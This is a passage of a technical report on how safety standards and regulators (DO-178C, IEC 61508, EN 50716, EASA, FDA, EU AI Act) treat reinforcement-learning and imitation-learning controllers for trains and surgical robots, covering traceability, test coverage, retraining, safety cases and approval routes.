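DO-178C distinguishes between high-level and low-level requirements. A high-level requirement might be that the train must not enter a curve above the speed limit. Low-level requirements describe the calculation in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. The safe-speed rule of Zhou and colleagues would make a good low-level requirement because it gives one formula and defines every quantity in it.

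Traceability means that an assessor can follow links from each requirement to the code and tests, and back again. Following them forwards can reveal a requirement that nobody implemented, while following them backwards can reveal code that no requirement calls for and that could do something nobody intended.

High-level requirements still apply to a learned policy, since a train must obey the speed limit whatever controls it. A reward function, a simulator and a training algorithm replace the low-level requirements, but none of them specifies what the policy must do in a particular state.

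An assessor cannot usefully trace a single weight in a learned policy to a particular requirement. For example, a policy with three inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and one output has 4,352 weights. If one of them is −0.0314, it can affect the brake command at every speed and location, so it helps to implement every requirement. If engineers trained the policy again from another seed, the same weight might be 0.27 and the train might drive in much the same way.

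Engineers cannot trace a trained network's weights to the machine's requirements. This is the only break in traceability, since they can treat the network's layers and weights as a specification and trace every line of code to it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft aviation standard for machine learning, identifies the same gap. EASA (2026) also told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

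In its guidance, EASA asks developers to trace which data and training steps produced each version of the model. After an accident, investigators can use this record to reconstruct how the policy was produced, but the record does not explain why the policy brakes when it does.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508 recommends MC/DC at every level, but highly recommends it only at SIL 4.

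Suppose software unlocks a train's doors if the train is stationary and either it is at a platform or someone has pulled the emergency release. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Stationary | At platform | Emergency release | Doors unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
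| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the train is stationary, tests 1 and 3 only in the platform, and tests 3 and 4 only in the emergency release. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the software would unlock the doors of a moving train in test 2.

The code that runs a neural network has very few decisions. For each neuron, it adds up the weighted inputs and, in the most common design, outputs zero if the total is negative. The program contains this "if" once and runs it for each of the 128 neurons. Almost any input makes some totals positive and others negative, so one test covers both outcomes. The decision has a single condition, so the same test also satisfies MC/DC. Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

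Tests of a neural network would usually reach 100% code coverage even if someone replaced every weight with a random number, which would ruin the policy. Coverage works for ordinary programs because unusual behaviour tends to have its own branch in the code, so a branch that no test has reached points to a missing test or requirement. In a network, any unusual behaviour comes from the weights, and every test uses nearly all of them.

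Engineers could instead require tests that switch each neuron on and off. A modest number of tests might be enough for that, but the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are on together. A network with 128 neurons has up to $2^{128}$ combinations, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Many can never occur, but the rest are still far too many to test.

### Code, timing and hardware

The program that runs the network is ordinary software, and the existing standards apply to it in full. Programmers can write requirements for it, review it and test it against known answers. The same goes for the code that reads the sensors and scales their values, where confusing km/h with m/s would make even a good policy fail.

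The timing of a learned policy may be easier to assure than that of some conventional controllers. A simple network with 4,352 weights performs 4,352 multiplications in every cycle, whatever the input, so engineers can establish its longest computing time fairly easily. An MPC controller that searches for the best plan may need many more steps in some situations than in others.

Hardware faults can corrupt a policy in ways that engineers already know how to handle. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number, and a single bit flip caused by radiation can change a weight from 0.5 to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Error-correcting memory and regular checksums protect weights in the same way as other data.

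If the policy shares a processor with a safety filter, the developer has to show that a fault in the policy cannot overwrite the filter's memory or take its computing time. Otherwise, both standards assign all the software on the processor to the level of its most critical part, so an assessor would judge the policy as strictly as the filter.

One additional check, specific to machine learning, covers the conversion of the trained network. Developers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one on board, often with less precise numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA expects evidence that the conversion has not made the model worse. For a policy, comparing the two versions on a list of inputs is not enough, because a small rounding error can recur in every cycle. Engineers should also run the converted policy in the closed loop on the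 computer that will be used in service.

### Independent assessment and tools

Both standards require independent checks. At level A, someone other than the author has to verify most of the work, and at SIL 4 a separate organisation has to assess it. The same parties should check a learned policy, but they need different resources. An assessor can read the code of a conventional controller. To assess a policy, they need the simulator, the reward function, the training records and enough computing power to run their own tests.

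DO-178C also requires developers to qualify a tool almost as strictly as level A software if the tool could put an error into that software and nobody checks its output. Training software and simulators count as tools because they produce the policy. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires developers to qualify the training environment if they want credit for it, but prefers that they rely on evidence about the finished model.

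This works less well for RL than for an image classifier, because engineers often test an RL policy in the same simulator they used to train it. An error in that simulator then affects both the policy and the tests. A second simulator from another team, or measurements on the real machine, would give the assessor much better evidence.

### Retraining and approval

An approval applies to a particular version of the software. If engineers change the module that calculates braking distance, they identify which other modules use its results, re-verify those and the changed module, and keep the existing evidence for the rest. Retraining a policy usually changes every weight, so there is no unaffected part for which they can keep the evidence.

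A new policy can have a better average score than the old one and still fail in scenarios that the old one handled correctly. Suppose the old policy fails in 10 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new one fails in 8. If five of those eight are scenarios that the old policy handled correctly, the new policy fixes seven failures but introduces five. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every scenario in which the result changed.

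Repeating simulated tests and proofs takes only computing time. For small networks, verification tools can also bound how far the new commands differ from the old ones, which might justify a shorter review. An autumn of braking on wet leaves or a series of animal operations is much harder to repeat. Strictly speaking, experience in service starts again from zero, so the ENEOS record may be two shorter ones.

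An approval can also become doubtful without any retraining. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that under EASA's guidance, a change to the onboard computer requires a new analysis, and the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. In a closed loop, the same applies to new brake pads or a different surgical instrument, because the unchanged policy's actions now have different effects.

A policy that keeps learning has no fixed version to approve. On a line with 500 trips a day, a policy that updated itself after every trip would produce 500 new versions a day. The FAA's roadmap limits the first approvals to models that stay fixed in service. At SIL 2 and above, IEC 61508 advises against software that reconfigures itself, although the standard was not written with RL in mind. A railway could instead train a copy of the policy on service data, then freeze, test and release it perhaps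 twice a year.

### New standards for machine learning

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so it describes methods but sets no requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function. It also sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that can meet existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A neural-network policy would probably belong to the second class at best.

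The successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to all types of AI unless otherwise stated and includes specific details on machine learning. Its scope therefore includes RL, but it may not tell engineers how to assure a policy. DIN, the German standards body, still listed the first part as a project in May 2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence*.

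Aviation is developing its own standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, started work in 2019. It first checked whether existing standards suited machine learning, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). It then began to draft ARP6983, which EUROCAE calls ED-324. According to the committee's 2025 presentation, the first issue will cover only supervised learning at level C or below, with models that do not change in service. RL is to follow in a second issue.

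The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate report on RL for 30 June 2027. That report will examine where the new standard falls short rather than set requirements, so engineers will have to wait even longer for requirements on RL.

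An imitation learning policy is trained by supervised learning to copy recorded actions, so a frozen one at level C appears to qualify for the first issue of the standard. But its mistakes can still compound in the closed loop. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. For an imitation policy, a developer would need to set those thresholds for closed-loop runs, not for error on held-out recordings.

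According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned instead that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence on, for example, how closely the model's output matches the expected output, how sensitive the model is to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. An RL policy has no list of expected outputs, so the FAA would have to adapt the first measure before using it for RL.

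EASA has gone further on RL than the other bodies, but so far only in a draft. The second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024, mentions RL without fully addressing it. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds RL and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA can base conditions for individual projects on the guidance in a concept paper, but developers still have to work out how to meet that guidance. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that regulators have not yet provided guidance on suitable tools and methods.

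The binding rules are less developed. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and RL will be added later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal is meant to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, but it had not appeared when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on the work in September.

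| Document | Status in late 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024, without requirements | Within the general scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 1 still a project in May 2026 | Within the general scope |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Excluded from the first issue and postponed to the second |
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Mentioned but not fully addressed |
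| EASA concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Draft, comments closed in August 2026 | Covered |
| EASA rulemaking | First proposal published in November 2025, second one pending | Postponed |

### Safety cases

Where no standard prescribes the evidence, a developer can still write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer divides this claim into smaller claims until a test result or an analysis can support each one.

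Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose such an argument for RL systems that keep learning in service. The top claim, G1, is that the system is acceptably safe. Four claims support it:

- G2: the system is in a safe configuration.
- G3: when it learns, it changes to a new configuration without introducing new hazards.
- G4: if it cannot do that, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
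- G5: it is in a fail-safe state.

The argument covers every condition the system can be in, including changes between configurations. Bragg and Habli leave others to supply the evidence for all four claims, and evidence for G3 would be the hardest to find. It would have to show, while the machine is running, that an update has added no hazard. Engineers find that difficult even after ordinary retraining, when they have plenty of time. With a frozen policy, G3 applies only when engineers release a new version, so most of the evidence needed is for G2. In surgery, G5 is also difficult to support because no single state is always safe.

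Bragg and Habli also warn against restricting learning too much. A system that never makes a mistake may not learn what is dangerous, and may stay limited to its designers' idea of safety, which could be too pessimistic. They suggest learning in simulation instead, while acknowledging that simulators differ from the real world. They also suggest that a system could update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. An assessor would have good reason to object, since a fault in the system could then corrupt the argument that it is safe.

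AMLAS-RL is a more practical method. Imrie and colleagues at the University of York adapted it from AMLAS, the university's guidance for safety cases on supervised learning. It has six stages, each of which contributes part of the argument:

| Stage | Main product | In the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the RL component | Limits on failed missions, time in unsafe zones and collisions |
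| 2. Requirements | A version that engineers can train for | No change, because the policy controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal tests and verification | Random layouts, plus verification runs that start near the obstacle |
| 4. Learning | The policy and a record of its development | Met the requirements in 1,000 internal runs |
| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Met them from random starts, missed two near the obstacle |
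| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system | Not carried out |

The developers do not see the verification plan while they work, so they cannot tune the policy to pass it. This proved useful when the runs near the obstacle exposed a problem that the internal tests had missed. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3.

The evidence for the requirements that the policy did meet is thin. The policy reached the goal in 60.2% of the 1,000 internal runs, against a minimum of 60%. With that many runs, the true rate could be from about 57% to 63%. The verification team also used 5,000 further runs to build a simplified Markov model of the vehicle, which gave a rate of 60.4%. That estimate is still uncertain by more than one percentage point.

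The vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the team checked only the average over all missions, which was 15.5. The average would be the same if the vehicle spent 40 steps in unsafe zones on a quarter of the missions and about 7 on the rest. In the extreme case, nearly three quarters of all missions could have broken the limit.

The published formulas also contain two apparent errors. The reward subtracts a cost that is already negative, so as printed it would give the vehicle 10 points for each collision. In the formal properties, the numbers for "reached the goal" and "collided" are swapped. The reported results fit the intended meaning, so the program was probably correct. But the reward does much of the job of a low-level requirement, so an assessor would have to compare the version in the safety case with the code that trained the policy.

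Imrie and colleagues ran the demonstration entirely in a simulator, which they assume matches the vehicle's world perfectly. The demonstration therefore did not test the gap between the simulator and the real world, a fallback controller or the effect of retraining. They plan to repeat it with a physical robot. They also cite another group's safety case for an RL component on a physical research car. That group used three of the AMLAS stages, after the component had been built.

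A third approach, SAFE-RL, replaces claims with questions. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) argues that writing a claim and then looking for support can reinforce a developer's bias. The framework groups 17 questions under three goals: readiness for real conditions, management of risk, and human control. The developer has to support each answer with evidence or an explanation.

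Three RL specialists each applied it to their own project. Two of the projects involved small drones. One kept the drones apart from obstacles and each other, and the other planned their routes and battery use. The third project involved small ground vehicles, although the abstract says all three involved small drones.

One question was whether the system could detect situations outside its training. The first specialist described a way to calculate how far each new observation is from the training data. The second had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. In the published table, the second answer nevertheless has a tick as well as a question mark.

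The questions uncovered a gap, which is useful early in a project. But the specialists assessed their own work, two of them co-wrote the paper, and the third had helped revise the framework. Dearstyne and colleagues report no flights or test results, so the exercise did not test whether any of the answers were true.

### Three positions on certification

The most cautious position is to keep learning out of safety functions, so that conventional certification works for everything safety depends on. Most railways could accept this, because ATP protects the train and a learned policy can still save energy in the ATO layer. Bragg and Habli consider this position unsustainable for future machines that have to adapt. It also doesn't suit some machines, such as surgical robots that cut tissue. The movement that treats the patient could also injure them, so a learned policy could not control the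 cutting.

Others would let a policy take actions that could cause harm, provided a certified filter checks them. A filter such as the safe-speed rule is easy to certify because its requirement traces to one line of code, coverage has its usual meaning, and retraining the policy does not change the filter. After retraining, engineers must still measure how often the new policy relies on the filter, since that rate helps determine the filter's SIL. The argument is weaker if the filter needs a neural network to locate an artery, because the filter then contains a learned component that must meet the full integrity level of the safety function.

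The third possibility is to certify the policy itself. EASA's proposed third issue and the planned second issue of ED-324 both move toward this. The present limit at level C matches what testing can achieve. A failure with major effects is typically allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could provide evidence of that rate within a year. For catastrophic failures, the same fleet would need 10,000 years. At the higher levels, developers would therefore also need formal proofs, which for now are realistic only for small policies with few inputs.

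For trains, a certified protective layer is the best supported of these options, because railways already have one and know how to assess it. Certifying a policy directly makes most sense at first where a failure would do little harm, as with the altitude adviser. A surgical policy that turns camera images into movements needs either a filter that can recognise tissue or a standard for certifying the policy itself, and neither was available in late 2026.

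## What railway and medical-device rules allow today

The European software standard for railways explicitly advises against using machine learning in safety functions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises surgical robots for sale in the United States, has no equivalent rule and judges a device by its intended use and the supporting evidence.

### The railway software standard

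EN 50716 has been the European standard for railway software since November 2023. It replaced EN 50128, which covered signalling, and EN 50657, which covered software on board trains. The text, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), includes a Table A.3 that rates 19 techniques for designing software. Its ratings go from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with a lower grade called Basic Integrity for functions that need less than SIL 1. These are the entries that matter most for a learned policy, together with some from other tables in the standard:

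| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |
| Safety bag | – | R | R | R | R |
| Traceability | R | HR | HR | M | M |
| Impact analysis after a change | R | HR | HR | M | M |
| Branch coverage in tests | – | R | R | HR | HR |

M means mandatory, HR highly recommended, R recommended and NR not recommended. A dash means the standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique. A safety bag is a separate monitor that stops the main software from doing something unsafe, much like a safety filter. The standard therefore recommends the filter at the same levels where it advises against the learned policy.

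Because "not recommended" is weaker than a ban, a developer may still use machine learning at SIL 4, but has to explain why in the software quality assurance plan or a document linked to it. An independent assessor then decides whether the explanation is good enough. The assessor must accept any of the standard's approved combinations of techniques and check only that the developer applied them correctly, but none of these combinations includes machine learning. For any other justified choice, the assessor "may find this acceptable", so the developer has no assurance of acceptance before doing the work.

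Like other European standards, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. But once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A developer who departs from the usual techniques has to justify that choice case by case.

Even a sympathetic assessor could not waive the table's other requirements. Traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and nobody can trace a network's weights to the train's requirements. The approved combinations for testing at these levels also include either formal proof or static analysis (analysing the code without running it), so a developer would need to justify several departures at once.

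### The 2026 draft amendment

CENELEC circulated a draft amendment on AI in April 2026, with comments due by 26 June. The draft leaves every rating unchanged. The text in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Railway Applications*, shows that the only change to the machine-learning line is a more precise reference to an annex. The catalogue gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

According to *Railway Applications* (2026), a page from the Estonian standards body EVS, the working group kept the ratings because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are still at an early stage. The group wanted to clear up misunderstandings and let developers explore AI where this is safe.

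The draft clarifies that Table A.3 covers software that runs in service and does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of data and source code, which could help RL developers. If a railway ran RL on an office computer to find an energy-saving speed profile for each section of line, then stored the profiles on the train, the table would not directly apply to the RL program. Engineers would still have to test the profiles, because EN 50716 makes functional testing of such data mandatory at every level, but a speed profile is much easier to check than a policy.

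The draft's annex treats the trained model as software and requires the overall software to match the integrity level of the function it performs. A supplier who argued that a policy's weights are data too would therefore seem to have a weak case.

The annex also lists four problems that it considers unsolved:

- making the training data complete and accurate enough;
- verifying the trained software;
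- checking that it has learned the correct function;
- adversarial attacks and missing causality.

On the second point, the draft claims that nobody can analyse the structure of trained software, so static analysis cannot supplement testing. This is too strong for small policies, since several tools in the 2026 verification competition proved that small neural-network controllers were safe in a model of the machine. The claim is nearly true for policies that work from camera images.

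The annex describes machine learning as a process that begins with a training data set. This suits imitation learning, but an RL policy generates its training data by acting in a simulator. The corresponding question for RL is whether the simulator and reward are right, and showing that the data are complete does not answer it.

### The view of the French safety authority

Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications* that EPSF, the French national rail safety authority, authorises only complete vehicles or fixed installations. It will therefore never authorise a learned component on its own. The applicant has to show how the component's outputs affect the rest of the train, and that the change does not make the railway less safe.

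Their example is a camera system that classifies what is on the track. If it sees a person, an animal, a tree or a rock, the train makes an emergency stop. If it sees smoke, the train speeds up to the permitted maximum. Mistaking a person for a tree is harmless because the train brakes either way, but mistaking a person for smoke could be fatal. A single accuracy figure for all the classes would not show this difference. For a learned driver, the equivalent difference is between errors that ATP would catch and errors that it would not.

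EPSF wants a learned component to be certifiable, auditable and reproducible. After an accident, investigators must be able to run the component in the state it was in at the time, with the inputs it received. Boucault and colleagues ask whether freezing the component before service is necessary and sufficient for this, and leave the question open.

The data is easy to store. Recording the inputs of a policy with three inputs and five decisions a second takes about 216 kilobytes an hour, at four bytes per number. Storing every version of a policy that updated its 4,352 weights after each of 500 trips a day would take less than 9 megabytes a day. Recording the inputs of a policy that receives small colour images would take about 2.7 gigabytes an hour without compression. If the policy has a memory or makes random choices, the recorder has to store those as well.

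Freezing the policy would let investigators reproduce its commands exactly. It also seems necessary in practice, because nobody would have assessed the versions in service if the policy kept updating.

Boucault and colleagues expect the safety argument to be partly statistical, because they doubt that anyone can formally prove a component's accuracy today. A statistical argument fits poorly with EN 50716, which relies on development methods rather than measured error rates for software. Their paper describes RL but applies its requirements only to perception trained by supervised learning, so a railway that proposed an RL driver in France would have to work out with EPSF how the requirements apply.

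### The European risk assessment

Since 2013, an EU regulation has prescribed a common method for assessing the risk of changes to the railway. The organisation that wants the change, called the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant. The proposer considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and how easily it could monitor and reverse the change. It also has to count recent smaller changes, so that it cannot avoid an assessment by splitting a large change into small ones.

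If the change is significant, the proposer lists the hazards and justifies each one in one of three ways:

- It can follow a recognised code of practice.
- It can compare the new system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe.
- It can estimate the risk explicitly.

An independent assessment body then checks whether the proposer has applied the method properly and whether the results are suitable. It writes a report, and the proposer declares that it has controlled the hazards. EPSF, rather than the assessment body, authorises trains in France, and the EU's railway agency authorises those that run in several countries.

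The regulation sets design targets for explicit risk estimates. A technical function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. If the failure could kill only a very small number of people, the target is once in ten million hours. These rates do not cover design errors, for which the regulation relies on the development processes in recognised standards. For railway software, that standard is EN 50716, which advises against machine learning.

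### A learned driver beneath ATP

If a frozen RL policy controlled traction and braking on a high-speed train, with ETCS supervising the train's speed and a driver still in the cab, the proposer would probably call the change significant because the policy is new and complex.

Overspeed is the easiest hazard to deal with. ETCS already enforces speed limits on existing trains, and the RL policy does not alter ETCS. If the railway relies on ETCS to prevent overspeed, the driving software can stay at Basic Integrity, where EN 50716 does not prohibit machine learning.

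For repeated emergency braking, the proposer could compare the policy with the existing ATO system. If the existing system triggers one emergency stop per 1,000 hours, and the policy runs for 3,000 hours without triggering any, the proposer can be 95% confident that the policy's rate is lower. Ten trains running ten hours a day would complete those hours in a month. The result would not cover other seasons, but a railway could realistically collect this evidence, unlike the evidence needed for SIL 4.

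Low adhesion is a harder case. On the line near Talerddig, the designers of the signalling system relied on drivers to adapt to very slippery rails. If the railway now relies on the policy to do this, the policy has a safety function. Suppose slippery rails require a train to brake earlier once in 1,000 hours, and the railway tolerates one dangerous overrun from this cause in two million hours. The policy may then fail to brake early enough on only one such occasion in 2,000. The tolerated overrun rate puts the function at SIL 2, where machine learning is not recommended.

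The railway could avoid this by having a conventional program lower the speed limit when grip is poor. That program would need the higher integrity level, but engineers know how to certify conventional programs. The railway could also rely on the driver in the cab, though this is less dependable.

A learned driver beneath ATP is therefore permissible in Europe, as long as the railway does not implicitly depend on it for safety. Basic Integrity software has far fewer requirements than SIL 2 software, so a supplier has a strong incentive to argue for the lower grade. The assessment body should look for any hazard that the previous driver or ATO system controlled and that the learned driver now has to control.

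The table would not rule out a policy like Meta-ATO, which adjusts its strategy as the train wears, because dynamic reconfiguration also has a dash at Basic Integrity. EPSF's demand for reproducibility would be the greater obstacle.

### A learned component inside ATP

Now suppose a supplier wants to put an RL policy inside the protective layer. ATP has to assume how hard the train can brake, and a cautious assumption reduces capacity. The policy would set the assumed deceleration using weather reports and data on the train's recent braking.

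At 350 km/h, raising the assumed deceleration from 0.6 to 0.7 m/s² shortens the calculated braking distance from about 7.9 km to 6.8 km. If the train can brake at only 0.6 m/s², it passes the stopping point at about 132 km/h. No other layer of protection would reliably stop it, so the policy would have to meet SIL 4.

Each way of justifying the hazard is then difficult. The recognised code of practice, EN 50716, advises against the technique. No learned ATP system appears to be in service for comparison. An explicit risk estimate would need a target of one failure in a billion hours, and the regulation would still refer the supplier to recognised standards for design errors. The supplier would also have to depart from the ETCS specification, which prescribes how onboard equipment calculates the braking curve.

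The proposal is still legal, and an assessor could in principle accept a very small policy with a complete formal proof. But the proof would need a model of adhesion, which engineers lack. A better use of learning would be to suggest settings during design, which engineers would then check and lock before the train enters service.

China's national standard for railway control software, GB/T 28808, derives from the international counterpart of EN 50128, so it probably also discourages AI in safety functions and allows more freedom in the ATO layer. Chinese authorities may apply it differently, however.

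### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell a robotically assisted surgical device. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document whose topics include stability and delay, control of the instruments' position, software, clinical data and training. FDA guidance contains recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach, and a draft has even less force.

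For learned policies, the most important part of the FDA draft is its scope. According to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), a post by Medmarc, which insures device makers, the draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon controls from outside the operating room, though the FDA adds that some of the recommendations may be relevant to both.

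It is unclear whether a policy that performs one step while a surgeon watches is in scope. The surgeon's supervision suggests that it is. But slides from the FDA's device centre define autonomous medical devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention", and their examples include surgical robots with autonomous assistance features. By that definition, the policy is autonomous and out of scope.

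The draft also excludes interventional catheters, according to Medmarc. It therefore probably would not cover the stroke robots that ARPA-H is funding, even if a doctor steered them by hand.

The draft may change before it is final. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want narrower cybersecurity requirements and have questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. The evaluation of simulations could matter a great deal for learned policies, since developers train and test many of them in simulators. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI and surgical robots are both among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

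### The December workshop

The FDA scheduled a public workshop on the excluded devices for 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, doctors and patients to discuss how to weigh the benefits and risks. Medmarc adds that the agenda included terminology and future policy. The FDA was thus still asking what to call these devices, and rules for them are probably some way off. There appears to be no published account of the discussion so far. (Anyone searching for one should know that US agencies now use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.)

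A discussion paper from August gives some idea of how the FDA may approach autonomy, although it covers medical devices that use generative AI, not surgical controllers, and does not commit the agency to anything. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two scales of risk. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures the harm from a wrong output. A device that a clinician supervises continuously would be treated differently from one that acts alone.

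The paper suggests testing such devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, first with benchmarks and then under clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside normal care without affecting it. This works for software that estimates a patient's risk, but for a surgical policy it has the same weakness as the comparison with past data at ENEOS, because the endoscope shows the results of the surgeon's movements, not the policy's.

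### A policy for one surgical step

A frozen imitation policy could, for example, place clips on the duct from the gallbladder. The surgeon would expose the duct, confirm the target and hand over control, then watch the policy work and be able to take over.

Most surgical robots have used the FDA's 510(k) route to market, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already being sold. That would be difficult for a robot that chooses its own movements, because it raises safety questions that surgeon-controlled robots do not. Its manufacturer would more likely have to use the De Novo route, for new types of device with low to moderate risk, or premarket approval, which demands more evidence and is for the highest-risk devices. Asking the FDA early would be sensible in either case, partly to settle whether the draft guidance applies.

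The manufacturer would then need evidence from patients. The FDA can allow a clinical trial of a device that is not yet on sale, but a hospital's ethics board must also approve the trial. To show with 95% confidence that the policy fails in fewer than 1% of operations, the trial would need about 300 operations without a failure. If the surgeon corrects the policy in 20 of the 300, the policy has failed 20 times, even if all the patients do well. The manufacturer should report both patient outcomes and how often the surgeon corrected the policy, because another surgeon might not notice an error in time.

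The FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control is only partly useful. It covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust the treatment automatically, such as a pump that delivers a drug to keep blood pressure steady. Citeline's *Four More Guidance Documents Released* lists the guidance as final. The guidance deals with delays, sensor faults, fallback modes and the return to manual control, which all matter for the clip policy too. But the policy does not hold a measured quantity at a target, and the guidance offers little help with the policy's main risk, which is clipping the wrong structure.

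### Changing the policy after approval

US law lets the FDA approve certain changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the changes, their risks, and the methods for developing and testing them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer of the clip policy could use such a plan to retrain it on more recordings of the same step, but teaching it to cut the duct as well would probably require a new application.

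Such a plan is easier to carry out for software that reads medical images than for the clip policy, which has to be retested in the closed loop after every update. If the plan requires 300 clean runs per version and the manufacturer updates the policy four times a year, the manufacturer must complete 1,200 clean runs a year on tissue or a convincing substitute.

The plan also needs a rule for a version that does better on average but fails a case the previous version passed. The rule could be to reject any such version, or at least to have a surgeon review the case.

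MedTech Dive reported that the FDA might finalise broader guidance on managing AI software over its lifetime if it had the resources. The agency is also paying for better data on devices in use. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, announced on 3 December that it will analyse 12 months of performance data from hospitals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 devices with AI, and ECRI warns that a device may behave differently across hospitals and patients. A surgical robot's learned policy is likely to vary in the same way, since hospitals use different endoscopes and lighting.

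### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats trains and medical devices very differently. In the version adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product or the product itself, and that product both appears on one of two lists and requires an outside assessment.

Medical devices are on the first list, so the Act's requirements apply to them directly. The manufacturer of the clip policy would have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An outside body must already assess the robot under EU medical-device law, and it would also check these requirements. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the manufacturer defined at the first assessment do not require a new assessment, which is similar to the FDA's change control plans.

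Railway products are on the second list, so most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under railway law. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components in road traffic management but not railways. A learned controller that drives a train therefore falls mainly under EN 50716, the risk-assessment regulation and the authority that authorises the train.

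The direct requirements for medical devices are not yet in force. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) reports that 2026 amendments delayed some of the Act's obligations to December 2027 or August 2028. The August 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to the second list. If that becomes law, surgical robots will be in much the same position as trains.

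Liability is a more immediate concern. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI, and EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to Legal 500. An injured passenger or patient can claim compensation for a defective control policy without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

### Where each sector draws the line

| Controller | Rule | Practical position in December 2026 |
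|---|---|---|
| RL driver beneath ATP | EN 50716 makes no recommendation at Basic Integrity | Permissible if another layer controls every serious hazard |
| RL component inside ATP | EN 50716 advises against it at SIL 4 | Legal with a justification, but very unlikely to pass |
| Policy for one surgical step under supervision | No FDA ban, and unclear scope in the draft guidance | Possible after a case-by-case review |
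| Policy that operates without supervision | Outside the draft guidance | No specific guidance |

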